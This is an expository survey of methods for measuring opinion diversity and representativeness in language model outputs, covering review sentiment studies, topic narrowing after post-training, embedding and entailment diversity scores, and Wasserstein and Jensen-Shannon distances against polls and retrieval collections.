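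One study took ten human reviews for each of 742 books from the website Goodreads and asked several models to write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked every review as positive (1) or negative (0). The study then counted the books with an average above 0.95. With at most ten reviews per book, an average that high means every review was positive.

| Reviews written by | Books with only positive reviews |
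|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base version | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 trained on example conversations) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2, chat version | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the spread was therefore zero for every book, as in hotel answer A. The base version of Llama 2 came close to the human figure, so Wu and colleagues suspect that most of the narrowing comes from alignment, particularly training on human preferences. People may prefer positive text in general, and models trained on that preference may then write positive reviews even of books that many readers disliked.

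Simple remedies helped only a little. Asking for a review in the voice of a celebrity, such as Margaret Atwood or Serena Williams, reduced the share of books with only positive reviews from 82.1% to 58.1% for the Llama 2 chat model, but only to 98.9% for GPT-3.5 and 97.6% for GPT-4. Sampling more randomly produced more variety but also more nonsense. At the most random setting, only about half of the Llama 2 chat model's reviews were coherent enough to keep.

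Newer models differ widely. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* used the same classifier to score sentiment from -1 to 1. The human reviews averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Among small versions of newer models, GPT 4.1 averaged 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.87. GPT 4.1 was still overwhelmingly positive, while Gemini's spread was close to that of the human reviews.

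That resemblance comes partly from the scale. The classifier scores most reviews near -1 or 1, so the standard deviation depends almost entirely on the share of positive reviews and hardly changes when that share is near half. An average of 0.45 corresponds to about 72% positive reviews, and the human average to about 52%. The models also rated each book from one to five stars, which leaves more room for moderate opinions. On this scale, Gemini's standard deviation was 0.86, well below the human 1.30.

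Even a sentiment spread close to the human one is weak evidence of diverse viewpoints. When Gemini wrote in the voices of different personas, its spread rose to 0.92, but its reviews covered only 34% of the groups of perspectives found among human reviews. GPT 4.1 with personas had a smaller spread, 0.73, but covered more of the groups, 50%.

The tilt towards praise also depends on the task and the measuring tool. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) used VADER, which scores the tone of individual words, and found generated reviews only slightly more positive than human ones. But the generated reviews contained a narrower range of emotions, with 14 categories in one set and 9 in another.

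Sentiment figures can show that answers have become less varied, but not which ideas have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) addressed this by tracking topics. They asked eight families of open models for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They tested both base versions and post-trained versions, which had gone through alignment and other further training. They sorted the solutions in the answers into 48 topics and estimated how post-training changed the odds of each topic appearing.

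Post-training made mentions of renewable energy much more common, and mentions of alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy less common. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the larger post-trained models than for the smaller base models. At that ratio, if the base models mentioned it in 10% of their answers, the post-trained models would mention it in about 83%. A measure of sentiment could miss this change completely, because an answer about solar panels and one about economic reform can be equally hopeful.

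Small commercial models from early 2026, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the post-trained open models did, but still mostly left out economic and political alternatives. In a second test, on poverty and homelessness, post-training favoured universal basic income and worker retraining over reform of landlords and pensions.

Peter and colleagues compared models with their base versions, not with human writing or expert opinion, so their results show which topics post-training makes more or less common, but not how common each ought to be. The prompts also asked for the best solution, often in a single sentence, which encourages a model to give one answer. Asking for the range of proposed solutions might have brought back some of the missing topics.

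## Spread of meaning: embedding distance, clusters and effective numbers

Peter and colleagues had to sort solutions into 48 topics before they could see which ones post-training made rarer. Researchers can also measure diversity without a list of topics, by comparing the meanings of texts directly and calculating how far apart they are or how many different meanings there are.

### From an answer to a number

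A measure can compare whole answers or the separate claims in them, and *DIVERGE* does both. Suppose five answers about the hotel all contain the same praise for the breakfast and the same complaint about noise. As whole answers, they are nearly identical and score close to zero, although each gives two opinions. Splitting the answers into claims first would reveal both opinions.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, used a language model to split each answer into statements that someone could agree or disagree with, skipping plain facts, practical advice and remarks such as "as a teacher". Yao checked 398 of these statements by hand and fully accepted 98.2%. The model therefore rarely invents opinions, but the check doesn't show how many it misses. The statements are also smaller than viewpoints. For example, "Ban the cars, because they keep hitting cyclists" may become two unconnected statements,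 a stance and a reason.

An embedding model then computes an embedding for each statement, as retrieval software does for documents. *Cosine similarity* compares two embeddings, and is 1 for identical meanings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Take four opinions about the hotel:

1. Street noise kept me awake.
2. I couldn't sleep because of the traffic.
3. Breakfast was excellent.
4. The room was overpriced.

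Suppose the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has a similarity of 0. *Mean pairwise distance* is the average of one minus the similarity, $s_{ij}$, over all pairs of the $n$ opinions:

$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - s_{ij}) .$$

One of the six pairs here is 0.1 apart and the other five are 1 apart, so the mean is 5.1/6, or 0.85.

A *cluster count* is the number of groups left after software merges similar opinions. With Yao's similarity threshold of 0.65, the two noise complaints merge and the count is 3.

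The count ignores how common each cluster is. *Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, take this into account. If $p_i$ is the share of opinions in cluster $i$, then

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}, \qquad D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

A higher $q$ gives more weight to common clusters. The shares here are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so $D_0$ is 3 (the plain count), $D_1$ is 2.83 and $D_2$ is 2.67. These are *effective numbers*, so a $D_1$ of 2.83 means the set is as diverse as one with 2.83 equally common clusters.

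With the *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, nobody has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. The similarities form a table, $K$, with a row and a column for each opinion. The eigenvalues of $K/n$, written $\lambda_i$, add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of meaning. The score treats them as shares:

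$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

For the four opinions, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025, and the score is 3.12. The largest eigenvalue comes from the two noise complaints, and the smallest comes from the slight difference between them. If the two complaints were identical, the score would be 2.83, the same as $D_1$. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers.

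These measures can disagree. The table compares two imaginary sets of ten opinions.

| | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated opinions, five copies of each | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten different opinions, every pair 0.56 apart | 0.56 | 10 | 6 |

Mean distance is the same for both sets, so it can't distinguish two camps from ten loosely related opinions.

Cluster counts and Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of opinions. Yao corrects for this by *rarefaction*, drawing random samples of equal size from each set and averaging the scores. The correction can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek produced 114 clusters per question without a persona and 107 when given an occupation, but it had also expressed more opinions without a persona. In samples of equal size, the counts were 60 without a persona and 80 with an occupation. Cluster counts also depend on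 the threshold. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.75 tripled the uncorrected count for the answers without a persona, from 61 to 183.

### Diversity within a set and between two sets

Two sets of answers can each be varied and still contain the same opinions. Following ecologists, Yao separates diversity within a set (alpha) from the difference between two sets (beta). For sets $A$ and $B$, which contribute shares $w_A$ and $w_B$ of the opinions,

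$$\beta = \text{VS}(A \cup B) - w_A \text{VS}(A) - w_B \text{VS}(B).$$

If one answer discusses the hotel's breakfast and location, and another discusses its noise and price, each has a Vendi score of 2. Together they score 4, so beta is 2. If both discuss the breakfast and location in the same way, the combined score is 2 and beta is 0. Yao also reports the *unique cluster ratio*, the share of clusters in one set that have no close match in the other.

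The experiment used 100 questions from real chatbot users about topics such as religion, gender politics and capitalism. Yao asked seven chat models these questions under up to 19 conditions. Fifteen conditions combined five levels of persona with three ways of collecting answers: single requests, three-turn interviews with one persona at a time, and group discussions among five personas. The other four were simple changes to single requests without a persona, such as adding an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. The table gives the mean pairwise distance for single requests to three of the models.

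| Persona | DeepSeek | Gemini | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.629 | 0.623 |
| Occupation only | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Name and basic demographics added | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.683 |
| Income, religion, politics and so on added | 0.676 | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| Life story added | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.705 |

Giving the model a one-sentence occupation increased the distance for all seven models and produced most of the total gain for most of them. Adding a name and demographics reduced the distance for three models, and a small human check suggested the same pattern but was inconclusive. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect, as did more random sampling. The most effective of the simple changes was giving the model a personality such as "analytical and cautious", which produced about 37% of the gain from an occupation.

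The choice of measure affects how useful personas appear. Compared with no persona, the fullest persona raised mean distance by similar amounts for single requests (13.6%), interviews (11.5%) and group discussions (11.9%). But it raised the number of clusters, after rarefaction, by 46% for single requests, 82% for interviews and 15% for group discussions. In the discussions, the personas moved opinions further apart without adding many new kinds of opinion.

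Interviews and discussions also produced different opinions. On average, 79% of the clusters from one had no match in the other, compared with 29% for two random halves of one set of answers. Yao concludes that about half the clusters from each method are truly absent from the other. That may be too high, because the random halves came from DeepSeek's answers without personas, which were less varied, and more varied answers would leave more clusters unmatched by chance. When Yao randomly divided 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of clusters had no match between groups, though some of this must reflect real differences between the personas.

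### Opposite opinions in similar words

All these scores use distance between embeddings to indicate a difference of opinion, but it often fails to do so. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the claim that he is not. Their embedding model gave the two a similarity of 0.94. In the hotel example, suppose we replace the second noise complaint with "Street noise never kept me awake" and the similarity stays at 0.9. Every score stays the same too, although two guests who agreed now contradict each other.

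Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether embedding models place a statement closer to one that shares its opinion than to one that shares its wording. They took statements that people had written on online deliberation platforms and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once with the opposite stance in much the same words and once with the same opinion in different words. Across 875 cases, four embedding models placed the original closer to the version that agreed with it 48.3%, 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

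These cases were designed to be hard. Blair and colleagues also tested the same four models on statements that participants had rated. The models placed the statement a person preferred closer to that person's own statement 58% to 65% of the time. People who share a stance often use similar wording, so similarity does indicate agreement in ordinary text, but only weakly. It is least reliable when opposing sides use the same terms, as they often do when arguing about a single policy.

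Yao repeated the analysis with two other embedding models and found similar rankings of the conditions, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. This doesn't answer the objection, because the models may share the same fault. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested one of the two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, by using it to retrieve arguments that support or attack a claim. Of the arguments it retrieved, 39.7% were about the right claim but took the wrong side.

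Further training can help embedding models separate opposing stances. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) trained them to do this on arguments for and against controversial claims. Sparacino and colleagues used this approach to reduce Qwen's error from 39.7% to 2%. On another test set, however, the share of retrieved arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, because the model had become more sensitive to stance partly at the expense of topic.

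The same fault can make a search for diverse documents drop one side of a dispute. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, picks documents one at a time. It gives each remaining document $d$ the score

$$\lambda \cdot \text{relevance}(d) - (1-\lambda) \cdot \max_{c \in S}\, \text{similarity}(d, c),$$

where $S$ is the set of documents already chosen and $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose someone asks about noise at the hotel and the software has already picked "Street noise kept me awake". The review that says the opposite has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first. A review of the breakfast has a relevance of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the opposing review scores 0 and the breakfast review scores 0.15, so the software picks the breakfast. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the scores are 0.45 and 0.28, and the opposing review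 wins.

Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, tried this method on a benchmark of contested questions, most of them with one supporting and one opposing perspective. They tested eight combinations of search method and document collection. With the method, only four combinations had a higher share of questions whose top five documents included every perspective, and all eight returned fewer relevant documents. Chen and Choi suggest that texts can differ in meaning without differing in perspective. When ordinary searches found only one side, it was usually the supporting one, so opposing views are probably most at risk from a penalty on similarity.

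### The Copenhagen study

In a study led by the University of Copenhagen, Wright and colleagues group claims by *entailment* instead of distance. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two claims match only if each entails the other, so the two claims about Shannon end up in separate clusters.

The researchers gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, with and without retrieval, and collected 1.7 million answers. Llama 3.1 70B split these into 70 million claims. Software used embeddings only to find the six earlier claims most similar to each new one, and a model trained to recognise entailment then decided whether any of them matched.

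A language model rated the coherence of the resulting clusters 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for clusters based on embeddings alone. But under the strict rule, 13.8% of the unclustered claims checked belonged in an existing cluster, compared with 0.4% under the embedding method. The strict rule therefore counts some paraphrases as separate claims, which inflates the diversity score.

That score is $D_1$ from the formula above, which ecologists call *Hill-Shannon diversity*. If one model makes twice as many equally common claims as another, its score is twice as high. Entropy, the logarithm of this score, lacks this property. A score of 3,110 is 19% higher than a score of 2,621, but its logarithm is only 2% higher.

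Samples of equal size would make repetitive models look better than they are, because a small sample soon captures nearly everything they have to say, while a varied model still has many rare claims to come. Wright and colleagues therefore compared samples of equal completeness. They estimated completeness as

$$V = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \cdot \frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1 + 2f_2},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims, $f_1$ the number of clusters with one claim and $f_2$ the number with two. The four hotel opinions have two clusters of one and one cluster of two, so $V$ is 0.625. We would expect about 62% of further opinions to fall into clusters already seen.

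Every model scored below a web search, measured using the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. This makes search 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, or GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release, wrongly gives the second figure as 18.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were usually less complete than the models'.

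Whether models appear to be getting more diverse depends heavily on the measure. Wright and colleagues found that diversity scores mostly rose over time, with GPT-5 scoring more than five times as high as GPT-4o. Retrieval raised scores substantially, and smaller models scored higher than larger ones. But when they measured the same answers by average cosine similarity, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, along with most of the improvement over time.

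The scores describe 200 answers taken together, not what one person reads, and they measure the diversity of claims rather than viewpoints. Ten equally common arguments about banning cars from a street would score 10 whether all ten supported the ban or five opposed it. Many of the topics were people or events, such as Claude Shannon and the Falklands War, and a large share of the claims about these will be plain facts. Answers that contain few distinct claims can't express many viewpoints, but even thousands of distinct claims might all support the same side.

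### Counting only answers that are good enough

The Hill-Shannon score also doesn't depend on whether claims are true. A model that invented a new birthplace for Shannon in every answer would add a cluster each time. Yao acknowledges that measures based on embeddings could similarly reward implausible or off-topic opinions.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose measuring *effective semantic diversity*, which is the diversity among outputs that reach a quality threshold. Kirsten and colleagues similarly count only valid answers.

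The quality threshold can reverse a comparison. Shypula and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models less varied in vocabulary and sentence structure but increased their effective semantic diversity. The increase came from producing more good outputs, which were not more varied among themselves. Suppose, for example, that two models each write 100 answers. The base model gives 20 good answers, of which 15 are distinct, and the trained model gives 80, of which 40 are distinct. The trained model repeats itself more but gives more than twice as many distinct good answers. Shypula and colleagues used tasks that didn't need human graders, so the result may not apply to questions of opinion.

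*DIVERGE* combines quality and diversity in one score instead of setting a threshold. It rescales both so that the lowest result for each question is 0 and the highest is 1, then takes their harmonic mean, $2QD/(Q+D)$. A quality of 0.9 with a diversity of 0.1 gives 0.18, while 0.5 on both gives 0.5. Because the rescaling depends on which systems are compared, adding or removing one can change the others' scores.

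A quality test can remove dissent when it is applied to opinions. The judge in *DIVERGE* rates factual accuracy, support from evidence, consistency and relevance. A hotel guest who reports a sleepless night has no evidence beyond the experience itself, so the review might score poorly on support. If a judge applied such a test to six positive reviews and four complaints, and rejected three of the complaints as angry or unsupported, the share of positive reviews would rise from 60% to 86%. It would be safer to require only that a review is about the hotel, makes sense and gets checkable facts right.

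## Distance between an answer and a population of opinions

Measures of spread and meaning describe a set of texts on its own, so they can't show whether its proportions are right. Checking the proportions requires a reference population and a measure of the answer's distance from it. The population here is the hotel's guests, with 60% at +20 and 40% at -20. Researchers commonly use three distance measures, and which answer is closest depends on the measure.

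### Three measures

Let $p_i$ be the share of the population at step $i$ of the scale, and $q_i$ the share of the answer. *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows as the answer underrepresents common opinions. If the answer has no share at a step where the population does, $q_i$ is zero and the divergence is infinite. This happens with all three hotel answers because A has no share at -20, B has none at +20 and C has none at either. The divergence also depends on direction, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes it for answer A from infinity to 0.74 bits.

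*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

For answer A, the average is 80% praise and 20% complaints. The guests' opinions are 0.15 bits from this average and the answer is 0.32 bits from it, so the divergence, which is the mean of the two, is 0.24 bits. The divergence is the same in both directions and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Many studies report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is 0.49 for answer A. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses this distance rather than Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is symmetric and bounded.

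Neither measure takes account of how far apart two steps are. *Wasserstein distance* (W1) does. It is the least total movement, share times distance on the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. Another name for it is earth mover's distance, after the work of reshaping one pile of earth into another. On a single scale, we can calculate it without searching for the cheapest way to move the earth. Let $F(s)$ be the share of opinion at or below step $s$. Then

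$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \left| F_P(s_i) - F_Q(s_i) \right| \cdot \Delta s ,$$

where $m$ is the number of steps, here 7, and $\Delta s$ is the gap between them, here 10. The table gives the cumulative shares.

| Share at or below | -30 | -20 | -10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guests | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
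| Answer B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answer C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Answer A differs from the guests by 0.4 at four steps, so its distance is 4 × 0.4 × 10 = 16. Moving 40% of the content by 40 points gives the same result. Answer B differs by 0.6 at one step, which gives 6. Answer C differs by 0.5 at two steps and by 0.1 at four, which gives 14.

### Why the rankings reverse

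| | W1 to the guests | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (praise only) | 16 | 0.24 |
| Answer B (right shares, muted praise) | 6 | 0.60 |
| Answer C (half rapture, half fury) | 14 | 1.00 |

By W1, answer B is the closest to the guests. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the closest is answer A, which leaves out every complaint.

The reversal occurs because Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the scale and treats the seven steps as unrelated labels. The mild praise in answer B is at +10 and the guests' praise is at +20, so 60% of the answer counts as entirely wrong. Answer A has the right label for the praise and is wrong only about the complaints. W1 uses the distance between steps, so weakening praise by one step counts as an error of 10 points and turning a complaint into praise counts as an error of 40.

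Jensen-Shannon divergence also stops growing once two distributions don't overlap. Answer C scores 1 bit, and so would an answer that contained only fury at -30, although the second answer is much farther from the guests by W1, at 34.

Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on how finely the researcher divides the scale. If we merge the steps into just praise and complaints, the divergence is 0 for answer B, less than 0.01 for answer C and still 0.24 for answer A. The ranking now agrees with W1, but answer C gets an almost perfect score because the measure no longer takes into account how strong the opinions are.

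W1 has weaknesses too, mainly that it can score leaving out a small minority the same as exaggerating its size. Suppose 90% of guests were pleased and 10% complained, again at +20 and -20. W1 would be 4 both for an answer with no complaints and for one with twice the right share of complaints. Measures that ignore order are better at detecting that a small group is missing. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.05 bits for leaving the minority out and 0.01 bits for doubling it, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for leaving it out.

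W1 also penalises blandness more than one-sidedness. In the original example, an answer that only described the hotel as average (0) would be at a distance of 20 from the guests' opinions, farther than answer A. Among answers that express a single opinion, W1 is lowest for the median opinion, which is praise whenever more than half of the guests are pleased.

### When order should not count

W1 needs categories with a meaningful order. Sentiment, agreement and stance usually have one, but viewpoints usually don't, because a viewpoint includes a reason. Suppose we number complaints about noise, price and breakfast as 1, 2 and 3. Replacing the noise complaints with breakfast complaints would produce twice the distance of replacing them with price complaints, and swapping the numbers for price and breakfast would reverse this. Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same result under any numbering,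 so it is the safer choice for a list of viewpoints.

We can calculate a Wasserstein distance without putting viewpoints on a single scale, as long as we know how far apart each pair is. Agrawal and colleagues define their measure this way in theory, using distances between embeddings of opinions. But ordinary embeddings often place opposite opinions close together, so a distance based on them could be small even when opinions are reversed.

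### Opinion polls as a reference population

Researchers first applied these measures to language models on a large scale by using opinion polls, which supply both the questions and the population's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They gave each question to nine models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. They then compared each model's distribution of probabilities with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

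They chose W1 because most survey answers have an order. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Kullback-Leibler divergence would treat the two models as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues numbered the answers and turned W1 into a score for alignment, averaged over questions:

$$1 - \frac{W_1}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, leaving out refusals. With four answers, the model that says "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and the one that says "not at all" scores 0.

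All nine models were further from the general population than the least typical of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from it as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. One of the newest at the time, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Telling models to answer as a member of a group brought most of them somewhat closer to that group, but they still matched some groups better than others.

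A high score doesn't necessarily mean that an answer represents a population well. On the seven-step hotel scale, the same formula gives answer A 0.73, although it leaves out two in five guests. A model can also score well by guessing. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers. A model that spreads its probability evenly would score 0.83, and one that always gives the most popular answer would score 0.67. This may help explain why OpenAI's small base model ada had the highest score of the nine for every ideological and income group that the study tabulates. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) uses Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare models' answers to 25 census questions with the real responses and, as a control, with an even spread.

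In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, but note that other measures work too. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

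The model was also much more certain than people were. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Asking the model to answer as a Russian could produce a caricature. When asked this way whether sex between unmarried adults is moral, it answered "morally unacceptable" 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russian respondents.

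Later studies often report both measures that ignore the order of the answers and measures that account for it. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports Jensen-Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, relies mainly on Jensen-Shannon divergence and another unordered measure, and adds earth mover's distance (W1) to account for order.

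The answers to many survey questions don't have that order. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, judged only about 40% of OpinionQA's sets of answers to be clearly ordered. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants a top job in business. OpinionQA numbers the answers 1 for having children early, 2 for waiting until her career is established, and 3 for not having children. The W1 distance from having children early to having none is then twice the distance to waiting. Averaging W1 over all the questions therefore mixes real distances with ones that only reflect how the answers were numbered.

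### From multiple choice to free text

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gives reason to doubt that they would. Models gave substantively different answers to a well-known political questionnaire when they weren't forced to pick an option, and their answers changed again in a more realistic open-ended setting.

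Merzlyakova and colleagues measured how format affects distance. They asked three small open models 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA in different formats, collecting ten answers to each version. Another model matched each free-text answer to one of the original options. The table compares the two formats, with both measures scaled from 0 to 1.

| | W1, multiple choice | W1, free text | Jensen-Shannon distance, multiple choice | Jensen-Shannon distance, free text |
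|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

All three models were farther from the public in free text, by both measures. In free text, Mistral was the closest to the public by W1, but Llama was the closest by Jensen-Shannon distance. The rankings may differ partly because the Jensen-Shannon figures include refusals and the W1 figures don't. Free-text answers that matched no option were counted as refusals, so a failure to match an answer to an option could look like a difference of opinion.

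The format can reverse the ranking. When the models instead rated their agreement with each option on a scale, Gemma was the closest and Mistral the farthest. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute part of the lower distance in that format to the way they averaged the ratings, not to the models representing public opinion more accurately. The study shows that format can have a large effect, but it tested only three small models on one subject, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is for current chatbots.

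Matching free text to survey options causes a more basic problem for measuring diversity. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares ways of getting survey answers from models, including some in which a model writes freely and a classifier then reads the text. The classifier is instructed to check whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one option. An answer that explains both sides of a dispute expresses no such preference, so these methods have no good way to classify the most diverse answers.

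Open questions can also have too many possible answers to list in advance. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compares OpinionQA, which has at most five options per question, with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where players guess what 100 people said. It describes OpinionQA as a much easier task. In one *Family Feud* example, 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. These answers have no natural order, so using W1 would require inventing one.

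### Distances in the Opinion-Aware RAG study

In retrieval, the same measures can compare the documents a search returns with the whole collection. Agrawal and colleagues calculated W1 between the sentiment of 20 retrieved documents and that of the collection. They prefer Wasserstein distance because it still works when two distributions have no steps in common. This lack of overlap is a decisive problem for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite, but a lesser one for Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays at its maximum.

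| | W1, plain index | W1, enriched index | Reduction | Rise in entity match rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% | 10.6 |
| Las Vegas hotel | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% | 37.9 |
| Bangkok hotel | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% | 37.2 |
| Honolulu hotel | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% | 18.9 |

The enriched index was closer to the collection in all four cases. This is better evidence than the rise in sentiment spread, because distance is measured against the collection and exaggeration can't improve it. The forum result looks less secure than the others. The study reports significant reductions in distance on the forums at 10, 40 and 60 documents, but doesn't list 20, the depth used in the table. It mentions no significance test for the hotels.

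If someone drew 20 reviews at random from the guests in our example, the sample's average distance from the guests would be about 3.5, because the shares would vary by chance. With five reviews, it would be about 6.6. Distances for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Even with the enriched index, the documents were much less representative than a random sample would be.

Better relevance may again explain part of the gain. If off-topic documents count as zero, as the study's other figures suggest, and the on-topic ones match the collection perfectly, W1 is proportional to the share of off-topic documents. On the forums, that share fell from 75.2% to 64.6%, which would reduce W1 by 14%, most of the reported 18%. The hotels fit this explanation less well, because Honolulu had the smallest rise in match rate of the three but the largest fall in distance.

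### Choosing documents to reduce the distance

Agrawal and colleagues changed the index and then checked the distance, while Thakur and colleagues used the distance to choose documents. Their system, WARP, starts from 200 documents found by an ordinary search, which a language model has already scored for sentiment intensity. Its target is the distribution of scores among all documents in the collection that discuss the topic, though a user could supply a different one.

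The simplest version, the W1 Minimizer, works as follows:

1. Discard the documents that don't discuss the topic.
2. Try adding each remaining document to the chosen set, and calculate W1 between the enlarged set and the target.
3. Keep the document that gives the lowest W1. If several tie, keep the most relevant.
4. Repeat until the set has 20 documents.

With the hotel's guests as the target, the method would choose like this:

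| Documents chosen | If the next is praise | If the next is a complaint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 | Praise |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | Complaint |
| 2 | 2.7 | 10.7 | Praise |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Complaint |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | Praise |

After five documents, the set has three reviews with praise and two with complaints, which matches the guests' split exactly. The method is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead, so it can miss a better combination. In the real collections, the distance levelled off after three to five documents.

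When few documents discuss the topic, the W1 Minimizer has little to choose from. For such cases, Thakur and colleagues designed a variant called W1-MMR, which keeps the off-topic documents and gives each candidate the score

$$\lambda \cdot \text{relevance} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\text{reduction in } W_1}{\text{current } W_1}.$$

It resembles maximal marginal relevance (MMR), but rewards a better match to the target instead of penalising similarity.

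The researchers tested WARP on about 8,000 documents from seller forums, 14,000 hotel reviews from Yelp and 13,000 car reviews. They chose 26 topics on which opinion was divided, such as hotel breakfasts and the resale value of cars, and asked six questions about each, 156 in all. The table shows W1 for 20 documents, with the share of documents on the right topic in brackets.

| | Seller forums | Hotel reviews | Car reviews |
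|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 10.33 (43%) | 13.60 (40%) | 13.33 (27%) |
| MMR | 10.31 (44%) | 8.67 (14%) | 9.64 (11%) |
| Determinantal point process | 11.69 (41%) | 5.63 (79%) | 7.38 (69%) |
| Jensen-Shannon Minimizer | 8.87 (51%) | 3.00 (94%) | 4.54 (86%) |
| W1 Minimizer | 8.84 (51%) | 2.76 (94%) | 4.14 (86%) |
| W1-MMR | 5.86 (45%) | 4.02 (19%) | 3.41 (22%) |

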